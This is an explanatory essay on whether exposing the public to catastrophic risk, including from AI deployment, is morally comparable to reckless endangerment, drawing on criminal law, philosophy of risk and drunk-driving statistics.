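# Is exposing the public to catastrophic risk morally comparable to reckless endangerment?

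## What reckless endangerment is and what the comparison claims

Reckless endangerment is the crime of consciously creating a substantial and unjustifiable danger of death or serious injury to others. Nobody has to be hurt, so a man who fires a rifle toward a row of houses can be guilty even if the bullet hits no one. The same moral idea applies to a drunk driver who gets home without a crash. He put others in danger for his own convenience, and his luck does not seem to excuse that.

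Some writers extend the idea of reckless endangerment to organisations whose technology carries a chance of killing very large numbers of people. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a rising canal bridge with a family in the back. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would decline. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, by the campaigners behind If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, calls even the more cautious AI firms "still reckless". Older industries such as nuclear power raise the same question. Whether the charge is fair depends on what recklessness is and how much of it applies to a company as well as to a driver.

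### Risk and risk imposition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five technical meanings of "risk", two of which are needed for an argument about endangerment. One is the probability that something bad happens. The other is expected harm, which is that probability multiplied by the severity of the outcome, often measured in deaths. Expected harm entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power stations, and is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines.

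These measures can rank two acts in opposite orders. An act with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person carries 0.001 expected deaths, while an act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people carries one. The second act is a thousand times less likely to kill anyone, but its expected harm is a thousand times greater. So anyone who calls the danger of a technology "small" or "substantial" should say which measure they mean. The reliability of the estimate matters too. Engineers know the failure rate of a familiar component from long experience, but for a new type of component they have only expert estimates, which may need constant revision.

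Risk imposition means acting so that other people face a chance of harm they would not otherwise face. The term is neutral, since a careful, sober driver imposes risk on every pedestrian she passes, and a surgeon imposes risk on a patient who has asked for the operation. Pure risk is an imposed risk that never turns into harm, as when a drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm to very many people at once, where the victims' fates are linked and the loss may be irreversible. Ordinary traffic may kill many people in a year without being catastrophic in this sense, because the deaths happen separately. Legislators sometimes use a much lower threshold than philosophers do. Missouri's statute on causing catastrophe, reproduced by the lawyer Combs (2024) in *RSMo §574.080*, counts death or serious injury to ten people as a catastrophe.

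### The elements of the crime

The most influential American definition of reckless endangerment is in the *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state legislatures. Under section 211.2, a person commits a misdemeanor if he recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, adopted the text in 1962, and its director later said it had some influence on thirty-four new state codes.

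Earlier statutes each covered a particular kind of dangerous conduct. Hawaii, for example, had separate laws against storing explosives in populated areas, scattering poison and releasing dangerous animals. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §§707-713 and 714* presents the general offence as a replacement for these special laws. The offence in the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* is not limited to cars or guns, and it can apply to corporations because the code's definition of "person" includes them where relevant.

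Most of the difficulty comes from the word "recklessly". Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code, a person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" acts recklessly if doing so grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

The word "consciously" means that the actor has to be aware of the risk. Section 2.08(2) makes an exception that covers the drunk driver in the comparison. Someone who drinks until he no longer notices a danger he would have noticed sober still counts as reckless. A prosecutor therefore doesn't have to prove that a drunk driver understood how dangerous he was, but would have to prove this about a sober executive. If awareness is part of what makes drunk driving wrong, the comparison should use a driver who knew, when he picked up the keys, that he was unfit to drive.

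"Substantial and unjustifiable" sets no numerical threshold for risk. The drafters' comments, which the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes, give the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient, reasonably thinking that the patient has no safer chance. Despite the high risk, the surgeon is not reckless. Jurors have to weigh the nature and degree of the risk against the purpose of the conduct and what the actor knew, and then decide whether to condemn it. The drafters admitted that any statement of this final judgement begs the question.

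Anyone who calls an act reckless has already judged it unjustified, so the label cannot also be evidence that the act was wrong. Someone who compares a company to a reckless driver has to show separately that the company's risk-taking was unjustified.

The "gross deviation" requirement keeps ordinary lapses out of the criminal law. For example, a driver who glances at the radio takes a risk that a law-abiding person might also take.

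The general defences of consent and necessity also bear on the comparison. When the threatened injury is serious, consent is a defence only in limited circumstances, such as when the danger is a foreseeable hazard of a lawful sport. Under section 3.02, a person may do what would otherwise be a crime if he believes it necessary to avoid a greater evil, but he loses this defence to a charge of recklessness if he was reckless in bringing about the emergency or in judging the need to act.

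### No injury required

According to the official commentary on section 211.2, shooting at an occupied building may be enough for guilt even if all the inhabitants happen to be out. A shooter who knows the building is empty is not reckless, because he is disregarding no risk to life. In *People v. Tunstall*, a New York case about dangerous driving, the judges likewise held that the risk of injury alone sustains the charge, whether the conduct is directed at a group or at one person.

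Courts disagree about whether reckless endangerment requires anyone to be in real danger. In *State v. Meier* (1988), a man fired two shots during a night-time confrontation with police at a farm, then walked toward the officers with his rifle pointed at them. When they took the rifle from him, they found it was empty. Four of the five judges on the North Dakota Supreme Court upheld his conviction, reasoning that the gun might have been loaded and that pointing it created a potential for harm. They relied partly on a sentence in the state's statute under which risk exists "whether or not a particular person's safety is actually jeopardized". The fifth judge dissented, citing courts in Vermont and Alabama that require actual danger and not merely its appearance.

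This disagreement matters beyond the law when nobody can measure the danger of a new technology. Suppose a firm releases a system that it believes could cause a disaster, but the system never could have, for reasons nobody has yet discovered. The firm is like the man with the empty rifle. On the North Dakota approach, it was still reckless. On the Vermont approach, it endangered no one, because the danger it disregarded did not exist.

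The drunk driver is a less secure legal example than one might expect. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* adopts the model wording almost unchanged. Yet in *Commonwealth v. Mastromatteo* (1998), the Pennsylvania Superior Court concluded that driving under the influence does not by itself establish recklessness. There must be other tangible signs of unsafe driving, a rule repeated in *Com. v. Jeter*. A drunk driver who stays in his lane may therefore have broken the drunk-driving law without recklessly endangering anyone under Pennsylvania law. The comparison has to rest on a moral judgement about him, which the legal definition of the crime can usefully guide but not settle.

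### Intention, negligence and accident

A man firing a gun can illustrate recklessness and the states of mind close to it. If he shoots at someone because he wants to kill them, he acts with purpose. If he only wants to smash a window but is practically certain that the bullet will hit the woman behind it, he acts knowingly. He is reckless if he shoots toward houses for fun, aware that somebody may be inside but hoping nobody is hit. He is negligent if he fires at an inhabited house that he takes for a ruin because he failed to notice the lit windows and the car outside. He was unaware of the risk but should have been aware of it. If he fires at a properly built range and the bullet strikes a flaw in the backstop that no inspection would have found, any resulting injury is an accident.

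Intending harm differs morally from risking it, even when the probability of harm is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry contrasts throwing a brick down at someone from a high building with throwing one down without first checking whether anyone is below. If the first thrower has bad aim and the second throws onto a busy pavement, the chance of hitting someone could be identical. Critics of a dangerous technology can therefore call a firm reckless without claiming that it wants a disaster, and a sincere reply that nobody at the firm wants one does not answer the accusation. But critics who show only that the firm should have seen a danger have made a case for negligence rather than recklessness.

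### The comparison as an argument

Laid out in steps, the comparison runs as follows.

1. A drunk driver wrongs the people he endangers, even if none of them is hurt.
2. What makes his act wrong is a set of features: a serious chance of grave harm, no consent from the people exposed, too little justification, and awareness of the danger.
3. Some deployments of dangerous technology share those features.
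4. So those deployments are wrong in the same way.

The argument is stronger than a loose resemblance because it rests on an explanation of why drunk driving is wrong and applies that explanation to other cases. The conclusion follows only if the listed features are enough to make an act wrong in that way. If drunk driving is also wrong for another reason, perhaps because the driver breaks a rule that everyone else follows, then a deployment could have every listed feature without being wrong in the same way. The list also differs from the statute on consent. Lack of consent is not an element of reckless endangerment under section 211.2, where consent is only a limited defence, but it has a much larger role in the moral argument.

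The claim that some deployments are comparable to reckless endangerment is modest. A single reckless chemical plant would make it true, and it doesn't imply that any particular firm is guilty. The interesting disputes are about which deployments pose "a serious chance of grave harm", which depends on both the probability and the size of the harm. One drunken journey threatens a handful of people, while a deployment might threaten millions with a probability that is lower or that nobody can estimate with confidence. The argument needs a way to decide when the size of the harm makes up for a smaller chance of it.

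Häggström's taxi example is persuasive partly because the passengers know that the risk is 1% and the benefit is five minutes, and because the driver asks them. If any of these details changed, the answer would be less obvious. For example, if a passenger were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, jumping the bridge might be right.

### Three meanings of "comparable"

Two acts can be comparable in being the same kind of wrong, meaning that the same considerations explain why each is wrong. For example, shoplifting and embezzling a pension fund are both theft. Step 4 is a claim only about comparability in this sense.

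Two wrongs can be of the same kind without being equally serious, as embezzling a pension fund is a graver theft than most. If seriousness rises with the number of people exposed, a deployment that endangers a city is worse than a drunken drive through it, and "comparable" understates the charge. Lawmakers have not agreed on whether it does. The American Law Institute's model code has a separate offence for recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe by fire, explosives, poison gas, radioactive material and similar means, but grades it as a misdemeanor, the same as endangering one person. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Pennsylvania Statutes* make endangering a person a misdemeanor and risking a catastrophe a felony. In *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld convictions for risking a catastrophe against people who had discharged hazardous waste into a mine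 that drained into a public water supply. Hawaii also reserves its felony of reckless endangering largely for "widely dangerous means", on the ground that someone who uses them is far more dangerous to society than someone who threatens one person or a few.

Equal blame means that the people who act deserve the same degree of condemnation. The New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree* includes a test of blame, since the felony requires both a grave risk of death and circumstances that reveal "a depraved indifference to human life". A graver act doesn't always deserve more blame. The directors of a company might expose far more people to danger than any drunk driver and still deserve less blame, if they investigated the danger honestly and got it wrong. They might also deserve more, because they had months to think about it with clear heads. Blame is also harder to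 assign in a large organisation, where hundreds of people may each have contributed a little to the decision.

When campaigners call something "reckless", they can be making all three claims at once. Evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the others.

### Where the main positions disagree

Some philosophers reject the claim that the driver wrongs people he never touches. One version of utilitarianism judges an act by its actual outcome, so it implies that the driver who got home did nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this reasoning with a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load. On this view, if nobody reinforces the bridge and it holds, the decision not to reinforce it was right. Few people find that easy to believe. A milder position is that the driver acted badly, and may deserve punishment, but did not wrong any particular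 person on the road.

Other critics of the explanation in step 2 agree that the driver did wrong but disagree about why. Utilitarians who go by expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) hold that the journey was wrong because its expected harm outweighed its expected benefit, and they give consent no independent weight. Rights theorists who give consent great weight have to explain why sober driving is permissible, since sober drivers do not ask pedestrians for permission either. A right against all imposed risk would forbid nearly every ordinary activity, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. Contractualists ask what complaint each exposed person could raise on their own behalf. Others emphasize reciprocity, the condition in which people impose similar risks on one another and share the benefits of the practice. Sober drivers stand in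 roughly that relation to each other, but it is an open question whether a company and the public ever do.

A defender of a particular industry can deny that it has the features on the list without taking sides in any of this. They may say that the chance of disaster is too small or too speculative to count as serious, or that the benefits are large enough and reach the people exposed. They may also say that the public has given collective consent, meaning authorisation through a legitimate procedure rather than each individual's agreement. The replaceability defence holds that the risk is justified because someone else, perhaps someone less careful, would impose it anyway. Critics of AI developers answer the point about probability with expert estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, respondents put the chance of a catastrophic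 outcome above 5% for each of 24 risks, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective precautions.

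## Whether a risk that never causes harm still wrongs anyone

Two men drink the same amount and drive home along the same road. Both swerve onto the pavement at the same bend. One hits and kills a child. The other misses a pedestrian by a few inches, and the pedestrian, who is facing the other way, never notices. It is less obvious what the second driver did to the pedestrian than what the first did to the child. The comparison between firms and drunk drivers starts from the claim that the second driver wronged the pedestrian.

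In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe discusses a similar near miss and distinguishes whether the driver wrongs the pedestrian from whether she harms him, meaning that she sets back his interests. Rowe thinks that she does wrong him on several plausible accounts. A person can be wronged without being harmed. For example, someone who secretly reads a neighbour's diary and puts it back has wronged the neighbour, but may have left him no worse off. The distinction matters in practice because many people believe that only those who have suffered a harm are owed compensation.

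Suppose a firm releases a new technology even though its own engineers estimate a 1% chance that it will cause a disaster that kills several million people. No disaster happens, and the public never learns of the estimate. Each account of what the lucky driver did to the pedestrian implies something about what this firm did to the public.

### Risk as a harm in itself

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003) that exposing someone to an unwanted risk harms them. People prefer not to face a chance of injury and have a legitimate interest in avoiding it. On her view, thwarting that preference lowers their welfare even if no injury follows. Philosophers call this loss "risk harm", to distinguish it from the "outcome harm" of the injury itself.

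Nobody disputes that risk can have harmful effects. A pedestrian who sees the car coming may have nightmares or stop walking home at night. But he suffers these effects only if he knows about the danger. If they were all that made imposing risk wrong, the firm would do less wrong by keeping its engineers' estimate of the risk secret, which seems implausible. Finkelstein's claim is stronger because it also covers a pedestrian who never learns of the danger.

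Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, tests this claim on a woman whose housemate plays Russian roulette with her while she sleeps. The gun doesn't fire, and the housemate never does it again. Bowen agrees that the housemate's act matters morally but denies that it harmed the woman. She presumably wants not to be at risk, but only because she wants not to be shot. Satisfying a desire of this kind seems to add nothing to welfare by itself. If a man wants snow so that he can ski, and it snows but he never skis, the snow has done him no good.

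Some people may dislike risk for its own sake, and Bowen allows that risk might harm them. But the housemate's act would matter even if the sleeping woman had no such dislike, so this kind of harm can't be why it matters.

It is also difficult to work out how much harm a risk does. Suppose an attacker exposes one person to a 50% chance of an electric shock and another to a 25% chance of the same shock. Bowen counts the shock as 100 units of harm and, for illustration, makes risk harm proportional to probability. If neither victim gets the shock, one has suffered 50 units and the other 25. If both get it, the totals are 150 and 125, although their injuries are the same. Finkelstein proposes that the outcome harm absorbs the risk harm, so that both end up with 100. But then the shock itself makes one victim only 50 units worse off and the other 75, which Bowen finds just as implausible.

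A defender of Finkelstein might compare risk harm to a drop in share price, which falls partway when bankruptcy becomes likely and the rest of the way when it happens. This explains how the harm of being put at risk can be absorbed into the harm that follows, but it counts against risk harm when no further harm follows. A company's share price recovers when it escapes bankruptcy, so by the same reasoning, the loss to a pedestrian endangered by a car should disappear once the car has passed.

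Rowe asks when the harm of being put at risk is supposed to occur. In one of his cases, a machine tumbles twenty lottery balls and fires a gun at a man on a bench if it draws number 13. There is no risk before anyone starts the machine, and the outcome is settled once the ball is drawn, so any harm from the risk itself would have to occur while the balls are tumbling. Suppose a perfect predictor can tell that number 13 will not come up. A guardian of the man's interests who knew this would pay nothing to stop the machine, though it would be worth paying to remove a real harm.

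One reply is that real people never have such knowledge. Rowe answers that the risk then exists only relative to somebody's evidence, and that a gunman's belief cannot set back anyone else's interests. His argument assumes that a draw can be predictable in principle and still have an objective chance. Rowe says that his opponents assume this too, but someone who thinks that objective chance rules out perfect prediction could reject the example.

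Another problem is that the same event can have several probabilities, depending on which group of events we compare it with. The pedestrian's risk is high if we compare the journey with other drunken ones, but much lower if we compare it with all journeys on that road on a Thursday. If the pedestrian wants only to avoid a high risk, whether the driver has thwarted that preference seems to depend on which group we choose. A new technology may have no suitable comparison group.

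Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, argues that unwanted risks can harm the people exposed to them, while acknowledging that this account is widely unpopular. If Zhou is right, the firm may have harmed millions of people who never noticed anything, and they might have a claim to compensation. But careful drivers also expose people to small, possibly unwanted risks, so a defender of this account has to explain why those people don't have a claim too.

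### Fewer safe options

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path. Even if nobody steps in it, the trap takes away the option of walking there safely. He relies on Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, according to which people need an adequate range of acceptable options to direct their own lives. Oberdiek accepts that the person at risk suffers no material harm, but holds that narrowing their options sets back an interest in autonomy. Rowe and Bowen therefore treat his account as another version of the view that risk is harmful. Someone could also avoid the word "harm" and say that the driver made the pedestrian less free.

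This fits the pedestrian fairly well, because for a moment the pavement was not a safe place to walk, whether he knew it or not. It fits the sleeping woman less well. She was not choosing anything, and it is hard to name an option that her housemate took away. The housemate put all her future choices at risk, but she kept every one of them. Babies create a similar problem. A baby cannot yet direct its own life, but playing Russian roulette with a baby is clearly wrong.

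The trap analogy also has limits. A real trap changes the path, but if a gunman has loaded a blank by mistake, his belief that he might kill someone doesn't change that person's options. And a trap that works half the time is much worse than one that works once in two hundred times, although both remove the option of a perfectly safe walk. An account based on options needs to reflect this difference.

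The autonomy account may apply better to the firm than to the driver. A pedestrian who hears about a dangerous road can take another. If a firm's technology could kill people anywhere, they have no safer place to go, so the firm has made all their options less safe. The firm's defenders could reply that people still have the same choice of jobs, homes and walks, each slightly riskier. Whether this counts as a loss of freedom depends on how much risk makes an option unacceptable. It is hard to see how the idea of autonomy could determine that amount.

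### Unchecked power

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of Google's self-driving cars and threw rocks at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to take part in a test. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) argues that accounts based on harm or lost options miss part of this complaint, because the residents were also objecting to the company's power to decide how safe their streets would be.

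The argument draws on republican political theory, particularly Philip Pettit's work. In this tradition, people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will and with impunity, even if that person never does. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes but could change his mind at any time. Maheshwari and Nyholm see a similar relationship in Chandler. Companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona, where the rules were looser, and no procedure required anyone to consult the residents.

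This explains how someone can have a complaint without being hurt or even knowing about the danger, since the enslaved man depends on his master's goodwill whether or not the master interferes. It may also imply that people who play frisbee in a park wrong others, because they expose them to a slight risk without asking. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that even this may involve an element of domination, but that the benefits of letting people play often outweigh it. They also concede that domination is not the natural explanation of what is wrong with endangering a baby or a dog, and suggest that different risks may be wrong for different reasons.

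Another objection is that the risk may be only a symptom of existing power. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, contractors sent janitors to clean Amazon offices without telling them that infected people had used the offices. One could say that the real problem was the contractors' power over people who needed the work. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that imposing the risk can strengthen that power, or extend it from someone's working hours to their health.

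On the domination account, drunk driving is a case of domination between equals, since the people the driver endangers could do the same to him. But it is doubtful that he acts with impunity, because the police may stop him and he could lose his licence or go to prison. A firm that chooses to operate where there are few rules is much closer to the master in the example. The domination account therefore supports a stronger complaint against the firm than against the driver. It also weakens the claim that the two do the same kind of wrong, because the driver mostly lacks the firm's unchecked power.

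Domination also has little to do with how likely the disaster is. Suppose the firm had needed permission from a public body that answered to the people at risk. Their complaint about the firm's power would be weaker, even if the body approved the release and the chance of disaster stayed at 1%. They could still object to the danger itself, so domination can't be all that is wrong with exposing them to it.

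*Imposing Risks: A Morally Risky Affair* adds exploitation to domination as a bad relationship that risk can create. In exploitation, one person takes unfair advantage of another's vulnerability. This fits a company that tests a product on people because they cannot refuse, but not the drunk driver, who gains nothing from the pedestrian's presence.

### The wrongness of what might have happened

Most people would say that the lucky driver did wrong because he could have killed someone. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, thinks this is basically right. He argues that risking an act is wrong because the act itself would be wrong. Killing the pedestrian would be wrong, so risking killing him is also wrong, other things being equal. On other accounts, the risk is wrong because of something it does to the victim, such as harming him or reducing his freedom.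 Maheshwari's view explains why it is worse to risk someone's life than to risk bruising them. It also applies to babies and people who are asleep.

The philosophers Tom Parr and Adam Slavny hold a similar view, that a risky act is wrong because it raises the chance that the features that would make the killing wrong will be present. Maheshwari objects that this doesn't always work. An intention to kill may be part of what makes a killing wrong, but a man who plays Russian roulette with a sleeper purely for fun doesn't intend to kill, and pulling the trigger doesn't make him more likely to form that intention. She therefore appeals instead to the general fact that killing is wrong. She accepts that other accounts may identify further reasons why the same act is wrong.

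On this account, the firm needs a strong justification for imposing the risk, because killing millions of people would be one of the worst things anyone could do. But the account does not settle how small the chance of killing them must be before the benefits outweigh it. Sober drivers also risk killing people, so we still need an explanation of why they may drive.

Maheshwari explains why the act is wrong but says less about whom it wrongs. Bowen sketches an answer, suggesting that people have a right against being put in a position where they could easily have been harmed, as well as a right against being harmed. He borrows an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who compares a ball lying in a hollow with a second ball perched on the point of a cone. Neither has fallen, but a slight breeze would knock the second one off. The pedestrian was like the second ball, because he would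 have died if the driver had steered slightly differently.

A very improbable event can still be one that could easily have happened. A lottery ticket with one chance in ten million could easily have won, in the sense that only a few balls had to fall differently. So the firm might violate this right by risking a very unlikely disaster, if a small accident, such as one user typing a different instruction, would have set it off. But if the technology could have caused a disaster only in circumstances very different from the actual ones, the firm did not violate anyone's right, even though its engineers believed the danger was real.

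### Fault without a victim

A sceptic might conclude from these difficulties that the lucky driver did nothing to the pedestrian. On this view, the driver was reckless and ought to be ashamed and lose his licence, but the pedestrian has no more reason to complain than anyone else. The view is plausible when the road turns out to be empty. The driver is then just as reckless as he would be on a busy road, but there is nobody nearby whom he could have wronged.

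The sceptic's view that a harmless risk wrongs nobody is less plausible when a particular person was in danger. Suppose the pedestrian later sees the near miss on a security camera recording. He would probably expect an apology from the driver, and it would be strange for the driver to apologise to a random person in another town instead. The sceptic can say that this reaction is only a habit learned from cases where someone gets hurt. But the pedestrian knows that he is unhurt and that the danger has passed, and he may still reasonably feel that the driver treated his life as unimportant.

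If the sceptic is right, the state might still punish the firm, but the people it exposed to the risk would have no claim to an apology or compensation. It may also be hard to find the person at fault. The engineer who made the 1% estimate may have argued against the release, while the executive who approved it may never have read the estimate. A decision could then risk millions of lives with no victim and no individual wrongdoer. This seems a good reason to doubt that fault in an individual's mind is all that matters.

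### Moral luck and blame

None of this explains why people condemn the driver who killed a child so much more than the one who didn't. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discusses a similar pair of cases in "Moral Luck". A drunk driver who swerves onto an empty pavement can count himself morally lucky. If pedestrians had been there, he would have been to blame for their deaths, although he would have been no more reckless. Blaming the two drivers differently conflicts with the common belief that people are to blame only for what they can control, since neither driver controlled whether anyone was standing at the bend.

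One way to resolve the conflict is to blame both drivers equally, either by condemning the lucky one more or by condemning the unlucky one less. Another is to distinguish how badly someone behaved from what he has to answer for. The two drivers behaved equally badly, but only the unlucky one has to answer to a child's parents. On this view, good luck doesn't make the lucky driver's behavior any less bad, and the same is true of the firm's.

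Criminal courts also punish people differently depending on luck. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, Lewis imagines two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with the same malice and effort. If only one hits, he will usually get a much heavier sentence, and Lewis asks what could justify this. According to Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), Lewis argues first that it would be fair to decide convicted criminals' sentences by lottery, and then that the present system already amounts to one. Anyone who attempts a crime enters the lottery, and his punishment depends on whether he succeeds.

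An obvious objection is that this gives equally guilty people different punishments. According to Pomona College's *Punishment lottery*, Lewis replies that they face an equal risk of the heavier punishment. Lewis was only partly convinced by this, and it is even less convincing for a catastrophe, because the heavier punishment may never be carried out. A firm that has killed millions of people may be bankrupt, and its directors may have died too.

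Psychologists have tested whether people blame unlucky agents more. Fiery Cushman (2008) gave participants short stories that varied what a character wanted and believed, and what happened. Judgements about whether the act was wrong depended mostly on the character's state of mind, while judgements about blame and punishment depended more on the harm caused.

Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) found that people judge a lucky and an unlucky agent differently depending on whether they compare the two. When the same participants judged both agents side by side, the great majority thought them equally blameworthy, though punishment was more sensitive to the outcome. When separate groups each read about only one agent, the outcome also affected judgements of wrongness and blame. People who read about a bad outcome tended to think the harm had been more probable all along, and so that the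 agent had been more negligent. These results suggest that much of the extra blame arises because people infer a higher risk from the bad outcome, and that they mostly stop assigning it when they can compare the two cases.

With a real technology, the public sees only one outcome, as the separate groups did. A single safe release is very weak evidence that the risk was small, but people may still conclude that it was. Suppose someone thinks the engineers' estimate of 1% and a rival estimate of 0.01% are equally likely to be right. After a release without a disaster, the probability they give to the engineers' estimate should fall only from 50% to about 49.75%.

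## Drunk driving and deployment judged by expected harm

Utilitarians who judge acts by expected value can condemn the drunk driver who got home, and they don't have to decide what he did to the pedestrian. They consider an act justified when its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and no available alternative does better. Suppose driving home is worth $50 to a man and carries $20 of expected harm to everyone, himself included, for a net benefit of $30. If a taxi would cost him an extra $10 but carry only $2 of expected harm, its net benefit is $38, so driving is unjustified even though its expected benefits exceed its expected harms.

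The expected-harm test treats lucky and unlucky drivers alike, because it depends only on the harm each could have expected when he set off. It doesn't take into account who bears the risk or whether they agreed to it. If expected harm alone is enough to condemn drunk driving, critics could apply the same calculation to a firm's deployment without mentioning rights or consent.

### The risk of one drunk trip

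The US road safety agency's fact sheet *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that 11,904 people died in 2024 in crashes involving a driver at or above 0.08% blood alcohol, the legal limit in almost every state. That was 30% of all road deaths. Most of the dead were the drunk drivers (7,247), and another 1,483 were their passengers. The remaining 3,174 were in other vehicles, on foot or on bicycles. Drunk driving probably didn't cause all of these 3,174 deaths, since the agency counts every crash involving a drunk driver, whether or not alcohol caused it.

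To get the risk of a single trip, we need to know how many drunk trips people make. The American public health agency, the CDC, estimates 125 million in 2020, based on a telephone survey that asked people how often in the past month they had driven after having "perhaps too much to drink". Dividing 3,174 deaths by 125 million trips gives about one chance in 39,000 that a drunk trip kills someone outside the car. (The years don't match, but the number of deaths was similar in 2020.)

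The real risk is almost certainly lower, because people under-report drunk driving. *Alcohol-impaired driving among adults* (Barry, Schumacher and Sauber-Schatz) used the same survey to estimate between 111 and 186 million trips a year for three earlier years. It considers these underestimates because the survey leaves out drivers under 18, some people don't realise they are impaired, and others won't admit it to an interviewer. Another government survey, which people answer on a computer, found about five times as many drunk drivers in 2018, although part of the gap may arise because it asks about a whole year. The count also depends on the definition, and an older NHTSA survey that included any trip within two hours of drinking alcohol found about 906 million a year. If there are five times as many drunk trips as the CDC estimates, the chance of killing an outsider falls to about one in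 200,000.

The economists Levitt and Porter (2001), in *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?*, found a way to avoid asking drivers anything. They looked at fatal crashes between two cars and counted how many involved two drunk drivers, two sober drivers, or one of each. If drunk and sober drivers on the same roads at the same hour run into each other at random, then

(mixed crashes)² ÷ (drunk–drunk crashes × sober–sober crashes) = (θ + 1)² ÷ θ

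where θ is how many times more likely a drunk driver is to cause a fatal crash. The number of drunk drivers cancels out: doubling it would double the mixed crashes and quadruple the drunk–drunk ones, leaving the left-hand side unchanged. If drunk drivers were no more dangerous than sober ones, the ratio would be 4. Using American data from 1983 to 1993, Levitt and Porter estimated that θ was 13, which corresponds to a ratio of about 15. If drunk drivers cluster on the same roads, they meet each other more often than the formula assumes, and the true θ is higher.

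Levitt and Porter also estimated that each mile of drunk driving costs other people at least 30 cents. According to NSF's *Drunken Driving Costs and Risk Measured More Accurately by Economists* (2001), a press release from the American science agency that funded the work, this is the value of the innocent lives lost. Levitt and Porter valued a life at $3 million, so 30 cents a mile means one death per 10 million miles driven drunk. A drunk driver would then have a one in two million chance of killing someone else on a five-mile trip.

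| Trip | Chance of killing someone else |
|---|---|
| Drunk, using the CDC's number of trips | 1 in 39,000 |
| Drunk, if there are five times as many trips | 1 in 200,000 |
| Drunk, five miles, using the two-car method | 1 in 2 million |
| Sober, five miles, using the two-car method | 1 in 26 million |

Estimates of the risk of a drunk trip differ by a factor of about fifty, and the true risk today is probably somewhere between the extremes. At one death per 10 million miles, 3,174 deaths would take about 32 billion miles of drunk driving. Spread over the telephone survey's 125 million trips, that is about 250 miles a trip, so the survey must be missing many trips. But 32 billion miles is also about 2,000 miles a year for each of the 15.5 million people who, according to the CDC, reported driving under the influence of alcohol in 2023, which seems like too much. Tefft and Dunn (2020), in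 *The Excess Mortality Risk and Prevalence of Drinking-and-Driving in the United States*, agree that surveys make drunk driving look more dangerous per trip than it is. They also found that the cost drunk drivers impose on others fell until 2012, when the trend sharply reversed.

The expected harm also depends on how drunk the driver is. NHTSA compared more than 3,000 drivers who had crashed in Virginia Beach with 6,000 who had passed the same spots at the same times of day. Drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% were about four times as likely to crash as sober drivers, and those at 0.15% about twelve times as likely. These figures cover all crashes, most of which kill nobody. But 68% of deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes in 2024 involved a driver at 0.15% or above.

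### Whether a single trip fails the test

To weigh these risks against the price of a taxi, we need to put a value on a life. The US Department of Transportation currently uses about $13.7 million, according to the American motoring organisation AAA's *June 2026 Impaired Driving Campaign Methodology* (2026). At that value, the expected deaths of other people from a five-mile drunk trip cost about $7 using Levitt and Porter's estimate of the risk, and about $350 using the CDC's number of trips. Including injuries, damage and the danger to the driver would raise both sums several times over. NHTSA values the total harm from alcohol-impaired crashes in 2019 at $296 billion, or about $29 million for each death.

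The drunk driver clearly fails the test at the upper end, but at the lower end the total is around $30, and a man facing a $40 taxi fare could argue that he passes. The thousands of deaths that drunk drivers together cause each year don't refute his argument, because expected harms and benefits both add up across trips. If each trip did more good than harm, all of them together would too.

A better reply is that he usually has cheaper alternatives than the taxi. He could have left the car at home, or agreed with a friend beforehand that one of them would stay sober. These cost little and remove most of the danger, so drunk driving usually fails the test even on the lowest estimate of the risk. But there are exceptions, such as a man on an empty country road with no phone signal and a long walk ahead of him. Many people would condemn him too, which suggests they object to something besides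 expected harm.

In *Is Drunk Driving a Serious Offense?*, the legal philosopher Douglas Husak questions the usual view that drunk driving is a serious offence. An offence's seriousness depends partly on how much harm it threatens, and the risk of a single drunk trip is small. A 2016 newspaper column, Observer Today's *Are drunk driving laws too harsh*, similarly calculates that an average driver who was drunk on every trip would go more than 2,000 years before being involved in a traffic death. It adds that a five-mile drive carries about a one-in-ten-million chance of dying, so even a tenfold increase would not make the risk substantial.

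In "Drunk Driving" (1985), the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock argues that drunk driving is wrong because the driver is reckless. Everyone knows that drunk driving is dangerous, and he risks other people's lives when he could easily avoid doing so. On this view, the reason for taking a risk matters as much as its size.

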